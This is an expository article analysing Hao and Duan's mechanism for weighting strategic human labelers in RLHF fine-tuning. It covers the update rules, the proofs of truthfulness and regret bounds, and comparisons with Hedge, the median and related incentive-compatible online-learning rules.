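# Hao and Duan's model of strategic labelers in RLHF fine-tuning

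## The model and its assumptions

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, tune them partly by asking people, usually called labelers, which of two responses is better. Labelers often disagree, and some may have reasons to misreport their opinions. Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan built a mathematical model of this misreporting in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, which they posted as a preprint in December 2024 and presented at ICASSP 2025, a signal-processing conference. In their proposed system, each labeler has a weight. The system compares past reports with what turned out to be right and cuts the weight most for labelers whose reports were furthest off. Hao and Duan prove that a labeler who wants weight then does best by reporting honestly, and that the system's accuracy approaches that of the best single labeler. Their extended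 version, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, followed in May 2026.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's choices into a training signal. In an early application to language, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four texts. They asked for choices rather than scores because people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained numbers. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the picks, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write text that the reward model scores highly. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on text like its training data.

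Later systems mostly use pairwise comparisons and convert them to scores by assuming the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, each response has a hidden score, and the probability that a labeler prefers the first response in a pair depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5; if the first response's score is 2 higher, it is about 0.88.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Under the RLHF objective with its penalty, the best language model for a given set of scores has a simple form, and one can run the formula backwards: a response's score equals a constant β times the logarithm of how much more likely the tuned model is to produce it than the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt,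 that extra term cancels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore trains the language model itself on the comparisons, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning response, $y_l$ the losing one, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each update makes the winner likelier and the loser less likely, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

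This loss requires a winner and a loser, but Hao and Duan's system produces a fraction, such as 0.7 in favour of the first response. One established way to use a fraction is conservative DPO, which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes. It adds 0.7 of the loss for a win by the first response to 0.3 of the loss for a win by the second. In the 2026 version, Hao and Duan attach the fraction to every training example but print the plain DPO loss, which has no term for it. Their theorems do not depend on which loss is used, because they cover only the quality of the labels and not the quality of the tuned language model.

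### Why exaggerate?

Hao and Duan's motivating example is a labeler who gives 0 or 10 on a ten-point scale to shift the average. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives a numerical example. One evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. Rating it 3 would make the average 5, but rating it 0 would bring the average down to 4, closer to the evaluator's true rating. If the system used the median instead, the result would be 6 with either rating.

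The 2024 paper describes averaging as current practice, which is only loosely true. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor label most comparisons for InstructGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), so there was usually nothing to average. Most comparisons in the experiments of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) also got one label. When several people label the same pair, many developers take a majority vote, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Pooling everyone's votes to train one reward model is still a kind of averaging. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, such a model ranks responses by how often the population prefers each one to a randomly drawn alternative.

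But a labeler who votes for one response or the other cannot exaggerate, because mild and strong preferences produce the same vote. The only possible lie is to flip it. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes such binary labels as the typical format. Hao and Duan need each labeler to submit a number between 0 and 1, the sort of answer that Ziegler and colleagues had found people bad at giving consistently. So their model is a better fit for a system that a developer might build than for the ones just described.

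### The three stages of a time slot

Time runs in slots, $t=1,\dots,T$, and Hao and Duan suggest a week for each. There are $N$ labelers, and every slot has three stages.

The system first draws $m_t$ prompts, with two candidate responses to each, and shows them to all $N$ labelers. For prompt $j$, labeler $i$ holds a belief $b_{ij}^t$, the probability that the first response is the preferred one. Hao and Duan call this belief the labeler's preference, and neither the system nor the other labelers can see it. The labeler then submits a report $r_{ij}^t$ between 0 and 1, which may differ from the belief.

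In the second stage the system combines the reports on each prompt into a weighted average, the aggregate:

$$a_j^t=\frac{\sum_i w_i^t\,r_{ij}^t}{\sum_i w_i^t}$$

Each labeler's raw weight $w_i^t$ starts at 1. A labeler's influence on the aggregate is their weight share, which is their raw weight divided by the sum of all raw weights. The aggregates are the training labels for a DPO step, which produces the new version of the language model.

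In the third stage, after deploying that version, the system observes the realised preference $p_j^t$ for each prompt, which is 1 if the first response was preferred and 0 if not. It then computes each labeler's squared loss on each prompt, $(r_{ij}^t-p_j^t)^2$, and shrinks the labeler's raw weight in proportion to the average loss over the slot's prompts.

Suppose three labelers report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on one prompt. With equal weights, the aggregate is 0.6. If the first response is preferred, their squared losses are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49. Suppose a run of such slots has reduced the raw weights to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The first labeler's share of the total weight has then risen from a third to more than half, even though all the raw weights fell. The same reports now give an aggregate of about 0.73, and the aggregate's squared loss falls from 0.16 to 0.07.

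Hao and Duan model the process as a dynamic Bayesian game. It is dynamic because a report in one time slot changes the weights in later slots, and Bayesian because each player has private information and must reason probabilistically about what they do not know.

### Regret and payoff

The system and the labelers pursue different things. The system wants low regret, which compares the aggregate with the best single labeler in hindsight. Let $L^t$ be the aggregate's squared loss in slot $t$, averaged over that slot's prompts, and let $L_i^t$ be the average squared loss that labeler $i$'s beliefs would have earned on the same prompts. Regret is then

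$$R(T)=\sum_t L^t-\min_i\sum_t L_i^t$$

The second half uses beliefs rather than reports. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) define the comparison in the same way in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, a forerunner whose forecasters also care about their weight. They point out that matching the best set of reports is a standard result but has no immediate meaning when the reports may be lies.

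Hao and Duan want regret to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per slot goes to zero. A plain average of the labelers' reports may not achieve this. Suppose one labeler out of five is always exactly right and the other four always report 0.5. The plain average is then off by 0.4 in every slot, a squared loss of 0.16, while the best labeler has no loss. Regret is $0.16\,T$, so the average per slot stays at 0.16 however large $T$ is. Regret can also be negative, because it is measured against the best individual labeler, and a combination of labelers can do better. If one labeler is perfect in odd slots and exactly wrong in even ones, and a second is the reverse, each has an average loss of 0.5 per slot, while a plain average of the two has a loss of only 0.25.

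A labeler's payoff is the sum of that labeler's raw weights over all slots:

$$u_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_i^t\right]$$

The labeler calculates the expected payoff from their own beliefs about the realised preferences. A mechanism is truthful for this payoff if the labeler maximises it by reporting their belief.

Many reasonable-looking scoring rules fail that test, and Hao and Duan give an example with a single slot and a single prompt. The system sets the labeler's next weight to 1 if the report is within 0.2 of the realised preference, to 0.5 if it misses by more than 0.2 but no more than 0.5, and to 0 otherwise. A labeler with belief 0.6 who reports 0.6 gets a weight of 0.5 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses, so the expected weight is 0.3. Reporting 0.8 instead gives a weight of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, which doubles the expected weight to 0.6. This labeler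 has no stake in what the language model learns, so the incentive to misreport comes entirely from the scoring rule.

### Do labelers want weight?

The 2024 paper opens with labelers who misreport to move the result toward their own preferences, but the payoff in its model contains no term for the result. Under plain averaging, the practice the paper sets out to repair, every raw weight stays at 1. Every labeler therefore receives exactly $T$ whatever they report, and nobody gains by lying. An evaluator who gives a 0 to pull the average from 5 to 4 earns the same as an honest one. The incentive to lie appears only once a system starts to reweight labelers, and the model addresses how to reweight them without encouraging lies. Someone who cares about the aggregate itself, or about the weight share, faces different incentives.

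Some people plausibly do care how much weight their input gets. Roughgarden and Schrijvers had in mind pollsters rated by FiveThirtyEight, a site that combined polls and published its ratings; a pollster with a low rating could lose business. It is less obvious that paid labelers care. Those who worked on *Learning to summarize from human feedback* earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they completed, and they would have no reason to care about a weight inside the training system unless their employer tied pay or further work to it. The 2026 version allows for this by describing the payoff as "influence or payment".

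Both papers cite the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who may announce a 25% chance of rain when they believe the chance is 5%. Roughgarden and Schrijvers attribute the bias to people's dislike of surprise rain, while Hao and Duan attribute it to forecasters wanting more influence on a platform's final prediction. The first explanation seems likelier for forecasts aimed at the public. If it is right, the forecaster has a goal that the model's payoff omits, and a reward for accuracy would have to outweigh that goal.

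### A right answer that arrives later

The scheme depends on the realised preference. In the 2024 paper, the system deploys the tuned model and learns from customers' experience which response was preferred. This is a strong assumption for ordinary chatbot prompts. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that their queries "do not have unambiguous ground truth". On four-way choices about sentiment and summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

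Customers presumably disagree too, which makes the 0-or-1 answer ambiguous. Suppose 60% of customers prefer the first response. A labeler who knows this should report 0.6 if the system records one random customer's verdict, but 1 if it records the majority's. The two rules produce different training labels, so labelers need to know which one the system will use to score them. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard RLHF already treats disagreement as noise around a common truth. Hao and Duan go further and assume that the system eventually learns that truth.

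The 2026 version changes the prompts to questions about whether live traffic data show congestion on a given route between 5:20 and 5:40 pm, or whether a 3.5 GHz radio channel is idle at a given place and time. The two responses to each prompt make opposite claims. Nearly 40,000 road sensors in California later provide the answer to the traffic question. For the radio question, the system decodes acknowledgement packets or consults a spectrum database after the transmission. Hao and Duan write that such checking is "unavailable in generic crowdsourcing tasks", and they name Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. This is a large concession, because rating chatbot answers looks much more like a Mechanical Turk job than like reading a road sensor. Although no sensor checks user ratings in the ChatGPT and Gemini apps, their introduction still offers those ratings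 as a motivating case.

Hao and Duan allow for mistakes in the checking. If the system records the wrong answer with probability at most ε, independently of everything else, a labeler's best report differs from their belief by at most ε. With a 10% error rate, a labeler whose belief is 0.9 should report 0.82. The bound depends on this independence, which would fail if customers systematically favoured longer or more flattering answers.

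The answers can be checked, which also raises the question of why the system needs labelers at all. Hao and Duan answer that the official data arrive too late to replace live reports. That is a convincing reason to use labelers when a driver wants to know about congestion now, but a less convincing one for training, since by the end of each slot the system has the right answer to every prompt in it and could train on those answers instead of the aggregate.

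### Forecasting and stating a taste

The model also assumes that a labeler's "preference" is a forecast of someone else's verdict, or of a fact, rather than what the labeler likes, which is the ordinary meaning of the word. A preference of 0.7 means that the labeler assigns probability 0.7 to the realised preference being 1.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labelers. They can copy the judgment of the system's designers, supply evidence about some fact (including what other people think), or decide, as representatives of the public, how the system should behave. The wording of a question can suggest which role is meant. For example, labelers supply evidence when asked whether most people would find an output offensive, but make a decision when asked whether the system should be able to produce it. Under Hao and Duan's payoff, every question is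 a request for evidence, regardless of its wording.

A labeler may dislike long, chatty answers but know that customers love them. Suppose the first response is long and the labeler thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning. Reporting 0.8 gives an expected squared loss of 0.16, while reporting 0.1, the labeler's personal view, gives 0.65. The labeler therefore keeps the most weight by predicting what customers will prefer. A labeler who reported the dislike instead would be sincere but would lose weight just as a bad forecaster does. The theorem's "truthful feedback" thus means truthfully reporting what the labeler expects, and the training data need not reflect the labeler's own preferences.

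Whether that is a defect depends on what the labels are for. Coyne argues that a developer who wants evidence on a difficult question should favour people with relevant expertise, and weighting by past accuracy is a natural way to do so. A developer who wants labelers to speak for the public needs a representative sample, and a scheme that silences poor forecasters works against that purpose. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* makes a related point about anonymity, the democratic rule that swapping two people's ballots must not change the result. Any weighted vote breaks this rule, though the paper leaves open whether AI training should obey it. The difficulty mostly goes away in the 2026 setting because whether a road is congested is not a matter of taste, but "preference" is then an odd name for what the workers report.

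## The update rule and what the proofs show

After each time slot, the system multiplies every labeler's raw weight by a number that is usually a little below 1:

$$w_i^{t+1}=w_i^t\left(1-\alpha\,\frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{j=1}^{m_t}\left(r_{ij}^t-p_j^t\right)^2\right)$$

The step size α controls how much weight a labeler loses after a bad slot. Hao and Duan set it to $\tfrac23\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$, which is about 0.12 for 5 labelers and 100 slots. At that value, a labeler who is exactly right on every prompt in a slot keeps all their weight, and one who is exactly wrong on every prompt loses 12% of it.

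### Why honesty pays

Take a labeler whose belief on a single prompt is 0.8. An honest report has a squared loss of 0.04 if the first response wins and 0.64 if it loses, so the expected loss is 0.16. Other reports do worse:

| Report | Expected squared loss | Expected share of raw weight kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9700 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.9808 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.9796 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.9760 |

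The same holds for any belief $b$ and report $r$, because the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$b(1-r)^2+(1-b)r^2=(r-b)^2+b(1-b)$$

The labeler cannot change the second part, and the first is zero only when the report equals the belief. With several prompts, the expected average loss is the average of the expected losses, so the labeler can treat each prompt separately.

A misreport of size $d$ therefore adds $d^2$ to the expected loss, so small lies are barely penalized. Shading a report by 0.05 reduces the labeler's weight by 0.03% at α = 0.12, and almost any outside reason to shade would outweigh that. Large lies reduce the weight substantially if the labeler keeps telling them. If the labeler's belief is 0.8 on every prompt, the expected raw weight after 100 slots is 0.144 with honest reports and 0.088 if the labeler always reports 1.

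The payoff is the sum of raw weights over all slots, so the proof also has to extend from one slot to many. Hao and Duan do this by stating in one sentence that a deviation now lowers the next weight and all later ones. This holds if today's answer carries no information about how well the labeler will do later, because today's factor then simply multiplies every later weight, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose a jam today would reveal roadworks that make the coming weeks easy to predict. The labeler believes a jam has probability 0.8, and each unit of weight carried forward will add a total of 50 to the payoff if there is a jam and 40 if there is not. Weight is then worth more after a jam, and the best report is $0.8\times50/(0.8\times50+0.2\times40)$, or about 0.83. In the 2026 version, Hao and Duan assume that answers are independent across slots, but they state this only in the proof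 of a different result.

The labeler has no reason to take care over its final report, because its payoff counts weights only up to $w_i^T$ and that report affects only the weight after that. A careless final report adds at most 1 to the regret.

### Why Hedge rewards exaggeration

Hedge, a standard algorithm in online learning, uses nearly the same update. It multiplies the weight by $e^{-\eta\times\text{loss}}$, where η is its step size, and for small η this is almost equal to $1-\eta\times\text{loss}$. But Hao and Duan prove in the 2026 version that Hedge is not truthful for the same payoff. Labelers gain by reporting a value higher than their belief if that belief is above 0.5, and lower if it is below 0.5.

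The two rules differ in how risk affects the expected weight. Under the linear rule, the expected weight depends only on the expected loss. Under the exponential rule, each extra unit of loss removes less weight than the one before, so a gamble between a tiny loss and a huge one, such as an extreme report, leaves more weight on average than a fixed loss with the same mean.

The linear rule is exactly truthful, but this adds very little over Hedge at the step sizes in Hao and Duan's theorem. Under Hedge with η = 0.12, the best report for a belief of 0.8 is about 0.81, and it raises the labeler's expected weight by less than 0.002%. At η = 1 the best report is 0.90. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) had already noted in passing that Hedge is not truthful, along with a 2021 proof by Frongillo and colleagues that it is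 approximately truthful. Under some assumptions, approximate truthfulness is enough for low regret.

### An older theorem

Roughgarden and Schrijvers had proved the linear rule truthful for raw weight in 2017. Their argument uses proper scoring rules, which pay a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome, with the highest expected payment when the forecast matches the forecaster's belief. The two best-known examples, according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), are the quadratic rule, based on squared loss, and the logarithmic rule.

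Roughgarden and Schrijvers consider every update that multiplies an expert's weight by a positive number depending only on that expert's report and the outcome. They prove that such an update is truthful for the next raw weight if and only if the multiplier is a proper scoring rule. The linear rule with squared loss meets this condition, and Hao and Duan repeat essentially the same calculation. The logarithmic rule cannot serve as a multiplier because it gives an infinite penalty when an expert assigns probability 0 to something that then happens.

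Absolute loss, the plain distance between report and outcome, fails because the expected loss is $b+r(1-2b)$, a straight line in $r$, so the best report is always 0 or 1. In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's example, one expert has belief 0.49 and another has belief 1. Together their beliefs favour the outcome 1, but the first expert reports 0 and the second reports 1, which produces a tie. They also show that with absolute loss and selfish experts, no natural algorithm of this type achieves vanishing average regret. Hao and Duan's result therefore depends largely on the choice of squared loss.

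The 2017 paper also covers collusion. Suppose a group of experts coordinate their reports to maximise the group's total expected raw weight. Each member's weight depends only on that member's report and the outcome, so the total is largest when each member maximises their own expected weight, which they do by reporting honestly. The rule is therefore strategyproof for raw weight, even against groups. This result does not apply to a group that wants to move the training label.

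Hao and Duan mainly add the application to language models, with many prompts per slot, and a payoff that covers all slots instead of only the next one. The 2026 version contains more new material, including a variant that uses feedback from one labeler per slot and a result about newcomers. If a newcomer starts with less raw weight than an established labeler but has a lower expected loss by at least Δ in every slot, the newcomer's expected raw weight catches up within $\ln(\text{weight ratio})/(\alpha\Delta)$ slots, rounded up. Hao and Duan describe this as adapting quickly. But if the newcomer starts with half the established labeler's weight, Δ = 0.1 and α = 0.12, the limit is 58 slots, which is more than a year of weekly updates.

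The proposition assumes that a newcomer starts with a weight below 1, which understates the difficulty of choosing that weight. Raw weights never rise, so newcomers who started at 1, as the original labelers did, would immediately outweigh nearly everyone. A labeler with a poor record could then gain by leaving and rejoining under another name.

### The regret proof

The second theorem bounds the system's regret. The proof works because heavy losses by the system would sharply reduce the total raw weight, but the total can never fall below the best labeler's raw weight. Let $W^t$ be the total in slot $t$, so $W^1=N$, and let $L_*^t$ be the best labeler's loss.

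Start with the lower bound. The best labeler's final weight is a product of $T$ factors of the form $1-\alpha L_*^t$. Taking logarithms and using $\ln(1-x)\ge -x-x^2$, which holds for $x$ between 0 and 1/2, Hao and Duan get

$$\ln W^{T+1}\ \ge\ -\alpha\sum_t L_*^t-\alpha^2T$$

For the upper bound, let $\bar L^t$ be the average of all the labelers' losses in slot $t$, weighted by their weight shares. The total weight shrinks by exactly the factor $1-\alpha\bar L^t$ in that slot, and a standard inequality then gives

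$$\ln W^{T+1}\ \le\ \ln N-\alpha\sum_t\bar L^t+\frac{\alpha^2T}{8}$$

Putting the two together and dividing by α leaves

$$\sum_t\bar L^t-\sum_t L_*^t\ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\alpha}+\frac{9\alpha T}{8}$$

If α is small, the first term is large because the system is slow to find the best labeler, while a large α makes the second term large because the system responds too strongly to individual slots. Hao and Duan choose a step size that balances the two terms, which makes the right-hand side $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$.

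$\bar L^t$ is an average of the labelers' losses, but regret depends on the aggregate's loss, so the proof needs one more step. Because squared loss is convex, the aggregate's loss is never more than the average of the labelers' losses, and the bound therefore applies to the aggregate too. In the earlier example of reports of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 with equal weights, the aggregate's loss is 0.16 and the average loss is 0.22.

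Hao and Duan use truthfulness only at the start of this proof, to replace reports with beliefs. The rest of the proof was already known for honest experts. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2008) analysed the same update in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, using the same two bounds on the total weight. Their analysis implies a limit of $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, slightly better than Hao and Duan's, which works out to about $2.12\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

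### How strong is the bound?

Because the regret bound grows like $\sqrt T$, the average regret per slot goes to zero, but slowly. A system that ignored its labelers and always answered 0.5 would lose exactly 0.25 per slot. Over 100 slots it would lose 25, while the regret bound for 5 labelers is 26.9. Even if the best labeler is perfect, the bound guarantees a smaller loss than always answering 0.5 only when $T$ exceeds $72\ln N$. That is about 116 weekly slots (more than two years) for 5 labelers and 332 (more than six years) for 100 labelers. If the best of 5 labelers has an average loss of 0.16, the guarantee takes 895 slots.

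These figures are calculated from the bound, which has to hold for the worst possible sequence of beliefs and answers, so actual regret can be far lower. In the earlier example of one perfect labeler and four who always report 0.5, the mechanism's regret over 100 slots at α = 0.12 is about 6.6, compared with 16 for a plain average.

A developer who expects at least one good labeler could also get a much better guarantee from the same rule. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues derive the bound $\ln N/\alpha+\alpha Q$, where $Q$ is the sum of the squares of the best labeler's losses in each slot. If that labeler's average loss is 0.16 in each of 100 slots, $Q$ is only 2.56, and a step size of 0.5 limits the regret to about 4.5. With the larger step size, labelers also lose more by lying, and the rule remains just as truthful. But the developer must guess $Q$ in advance, whereas Hao and Duan's step size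 needs only the number of labelers and slots.

When experts are honest, regret under squared loss need not grow with $T$. *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007) describes an algorithm whose total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most a constant that depends on the number of experts. But that algorithm uses exponential weights, as Hedge does, so labelers who want raw weight would exaggerate.

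### Averaging and the median

Hao and Duan compare their mechanism with two simpler ones and prove that both can have regret proportional to $T$. For averaging, they suppose that one labeler is always exactly right and that the others pull the average so far off that its squared loss is at least 0.5 on every prompt, so the regret is at least $T/2$.

This is an extreme case. With five labelers, the other four must be off by about 0.88 on average, so a system could get excellent labels by reversing their answers. With two or three labelers the construction is impossible, though milder examples still give linear regret. The result shows that averaging has no guarantee against a bad group of labelers, not that it usually does badly. When labelers are about equally good and make independent mistakes, a plain average tends to beat each of them.

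In the 2026 version, Hao and Duan replace averaging with a more sophisticated benchmark, expectation-maximisation (EM), which estimates both the right answers and the labelers' reliability from the reports alone. Labelers can therefore look reliable by agreeing with the majority. If one labeler is always right and all the others are always wrong in the same way, EM can settle on the majority's answers, which makes the regret $T$. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EM, because people use EM when they have no right answers to check against, while Hao and Duan's mechanism receives the right answer after every slot.

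The 2024 paper calls the median untruthful, which contradicts a classic theorem. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied voters who each have an ideal outcome and like other outcomes less the further they are from it. Suppose three such voters have ideals of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The median is 0.5, and the third voter wants it to be higher. Reporting 1 instead of 0.9 changes nothing, and reporting less than 0.5 moves the median further away. Reporting honestly is therefore optimal whatever the others do, and *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that the result extends to groups.

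Hao and Duan reach the opposite conclusion by giving labelers a different goal. In their version, only the labeler who reports the median receives any weight, and labelers compete for it. If everyone else reports 0.3, a labeler who reports anything else gets no weight, so everyone reports 0.3 regardless of their beliefs. The same is true of any other number. The argument holds for labelers who want to be chosen, but the paper opens with labelers who want to pull the result toward their own view, and the median gives those labelers no reason to misreport.

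In the 2026 version, Hao and Duan credit Moulin and prove only that the median's regret can be linear, even when everyone is honest. Their conclusion still lists the median among the untruthful methods. The regret result is sound, because with one perfect labeler and four who always report 0.5, the median is always 0.5 and the regret is 0.25 per slot.

### When the recorded answer is wrong

Errors in the checking shift a labeler's best report by at most the error rate ε. The score depends on the recorded answer, so a labeler with belief $b$ reports their probability that the recorded answer will be 1, which is $(1-2\varepsilon)b+\varepsilon$. This moves the report toward 0.5 by $\varepsilon|1-2b|$, so the shift is largest for confident labelers and zero for a labeler with belief 0.5.

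Hao and Duan also prove that such errors, at a rate of ε, add at most 2ε to the bound on average regret, a term that does not shrink as $T$ grows. At an error rate of 10%, this term is 0.2 per slot, close to the 0.25 that a system loses by always answering 0.5. At 12.5% it reaches 0.25, and the bound no longer guarantees that the system does better than always answering 0.5. The proof also omits the effect of shading on the labels, which could add as much as about 0.03 per slot at a 10% error rate.

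A system that knows its error rate can remove the incentive to shade. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) develops scores that are correct on average despite noisy answers. For squared loss, the system would replace the recorded loss $\ell$ with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell-\varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $\ell'$ is the loss the labeler would have had if the recorded answer had been the opposite. The expected value of this corrected loss equals the loss against the true answer, so the best report is again the belief itself. The correction can make a loss slightly negative, in which case a labeler's raw weight would rise.

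## What changes when labelers want something else

Hao and Duan's theorem applies to labelers who want to maximize their raw weight. But a labeler's influence depends on their share of the total weight, which can rise while their raw weight falls. For labelers who want a larger share, the linear rule is only approximately truthful.

### Wanting a larger share

Suppose two labelers each have a raw weight of 1 and α = 0.12. The first has belief 0.8 and expects the second to report 1. If the first labeler reports $r$, their next weight share is

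$$\frac{1-0.12(1-r)^2}{2-0.12(1-r)^2}\ \text{ if the first response wins,}\qquad \frac{1-0.12\,r^2}{1.88-0.12\,r^2}\ \text{ if it loses.}$$

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, an honest report gives an expected share of 0.501433, and the maximum is 0.501438, when $r$ is about 0.788. The share rises with raw weight at a rate equal to the rival's weight divided by the square of the total weight. Near the best report, that rate is 0.25 if the first response wins and 0.27 if it loses, so the labeler shifts the report slightly toward the second case. The gain is only about 0.000004 of share.

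Freeman, Pennock and colleagues described this flaw earlier, in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020). In their example, a labeler with belief 0.5 expects everyone else to report 0. The labeler's best report is then above 0.5. With ten labelers and α = 0.12, it is about 0.525, because a labeler gains the most share by being right when everyone else is wrong.

They argue that share is the more realistic payoff because reputation is mostly relative. For paid labelers, the right payoff depends on the contract. It is raw weight if the platform pays a fixed amount per unit of raw weight, and share if the platform divides a fixed budget in proportion to weight. Hao and Duan note that their theorem also holds for any increasing function of a labeler's expected total raw weight, but this does not cover share, which depends on the other labelers' weights too.

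Freeman and colleagues' solution is to update the shares directly. If $s_i^t$ is labeler $i$'s share and $\ell_i^t$ their squared loss, the new share is

$$s_i^{t+1}=s_i^t\left(1-\eta\Big(\ell_i^t-\sum_k s_k^t\,\ell_k^t\Big)\right)$$

where η is a step size. Labelers gain share if they beat the weighted average loss and lose share otherwise. The gains and losses cancel, so the shares always add up to 1 and the system never has to divide by a total. A labeler's next share is then a straight-line function of their own squared loss, which makes honesty optimal.

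This does not worsen the regret bound, which is $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, slightly better than Hao and Duan's. The same bound holds whether the system averages the reports or picks one labeler at random in proportion to share. In the 2026 version, Hao and Duan write that earlier schemes for strategic labelers use payments, cover only one-shot or offline settings, or lack a guarantee of vanishing regret in a setting like theirs. They cite Freeman and colleagues' rule, but it does not fit that description.

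### Looking further ahead

Freeman and colleagues' rule is truthful only for labelers who care only about their share in the next slot. Suppose a win by the first response would shift weight to a rival who is likely to do badly in the next slot. The weighted average loss in that slot would then be higher, so any share the labeler holds would grow faster. Because share is worth more after a win, a far-sighted labeler should report a slightly higher probability of a win than they believe. Such gains are negligible in Freeman and colleagues' examples, but they left open whether any rule could combine exact truthfulness for far-sighted labelers with vanishing regret.

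Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi solved the problem in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, which appeared in February 2025, two months after Hao and Duan posted a theorem about long-run truthfulness and vanishing regret. The two results do not conflict, because the payoffs differ. A longer horizon adds little difficulty when the payoff is a labeler's raw weight, which depends only on that labeler's reports and the right answers, but a labeler's share also depends on how everyone else does.

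In Komiyama and colleagues' mechanism, the system runs a new lottery for every past slot before each new slot. Each lottery picks one labeler at random and gives them a penalty point with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac14\ell$, where $\ell$ is their squared loss in that past slot. The labeler with the fewest points supplies the next label. Honesty minimises a labeler's expected loss and therefore their chance of getting a point.

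Each lottery gives a point to at most one labeler, and this limit matters. If several labelers could get points from the same answer, each would most want to avoid a point when the rivals got one, and would adjust their report accordingly. Komiyama and colleagues prove that a version with a separate draw for each labeler is not truthful.

The lotteries slow learning because each uses only one labeler's loss. The regret is of order $\sqrt{TN}\log T$, compared with $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for the simpler rules. For 100 labelers, $\sqrt N$ is 10 and $\sqrt{\ln N}$ is about 2.1. Komiyama and colleagues conjecture that every exactly truthful mechanism for this payoff must have regret of at least order $\sqrt{TN}$. That is a large increase in regret for removing incentives as small as the ones above. Freeman and colleagues, who had tested an earlier lottery scheme, expected their own rule to work better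 in practice, even with far-sighted labelers.

Komiyama and colleagues also need to assume belief independence, which means that each labeler thinks the answer and the other reports in one slot carry no information about those in other slots. Suppose this fails, and a labeler with belief 0.8 faces a single rival who reports 1. If the answer is 0, the rival's data source is broken and the rival will do badly from then on. If the answer is 1, the rival will be unbeatable. The labeler can win only if the answer is 0, so the best report is 0, despite the belief of 0.8.

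Hao and Duan's step from the next weight to the total over all slots needs a weaker version of this condition. As in the roadworks example, labelers must not be able to learn from today's answer how accurate they themselves will be later, but they may learn about their rivals. Even this is doubtful for traffic, since the same roadworks or school holidays can affect several weeks in a row.

### Hearing one labeler at a time

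Asking every labeler about every prompt is expensive, so the 2026 version includes an extension in which the system hears only one labeler per slot. It picks labeler $i$ with probability equal to their weight share, $\theta_i$, and uses their report as the label. Only that labeler's weight changes:

$$w_i=(1-\beta)\gamma_i+\beta,\qquad \gamma_i\leftarrow\gamma_i\left(1-\alpha\,\frac{\ell_i(1-\alpha/\theta_i)}{\theta_i}\right)$$

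Here $\gamma_i$ starts at 1. Dividing by $\theta_i$ compensates for the system rarely selecting some labelers, and β keeps every labeler's chance of selection above zero.

Raw weight is an odd payoff because labelers lose weight only when the system selects them, so someone it never selects gets the maximum payoff, $T$, without influencing anything. Over three or more slots, truthfulness is also not exactly optimal, though the gap is tiny. The fraction of weight a labeler can expect to lose depends slightly on their chance of selection, which depends on their weight, so a unit of weight can be worth different amounts after different answers.

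The rule as Hao and Duan define it does not achieve the regret of order $\sqrt T$ that they state. If every labeler keeps making errors, every $\gamma_i$ shrinks toward zero and every weight approaches β, so the system ends up picking labelers at random. Suppose one labeler always reports 0.6, another always reports 0.2, and the first response always wins. With Hao and Duan's settings for a million slots, the system picks each labeler about half the time after the first 300,000 slots, and regret then grows by about 0.24 per slot. As $T$ increases, this random phase takes up a larger share of the slots, so average regret approaches 0.24 instead of zero. The problem disappears if the best labeler is almost perfect, because that labeler's $\gamma_i$ barely falls.

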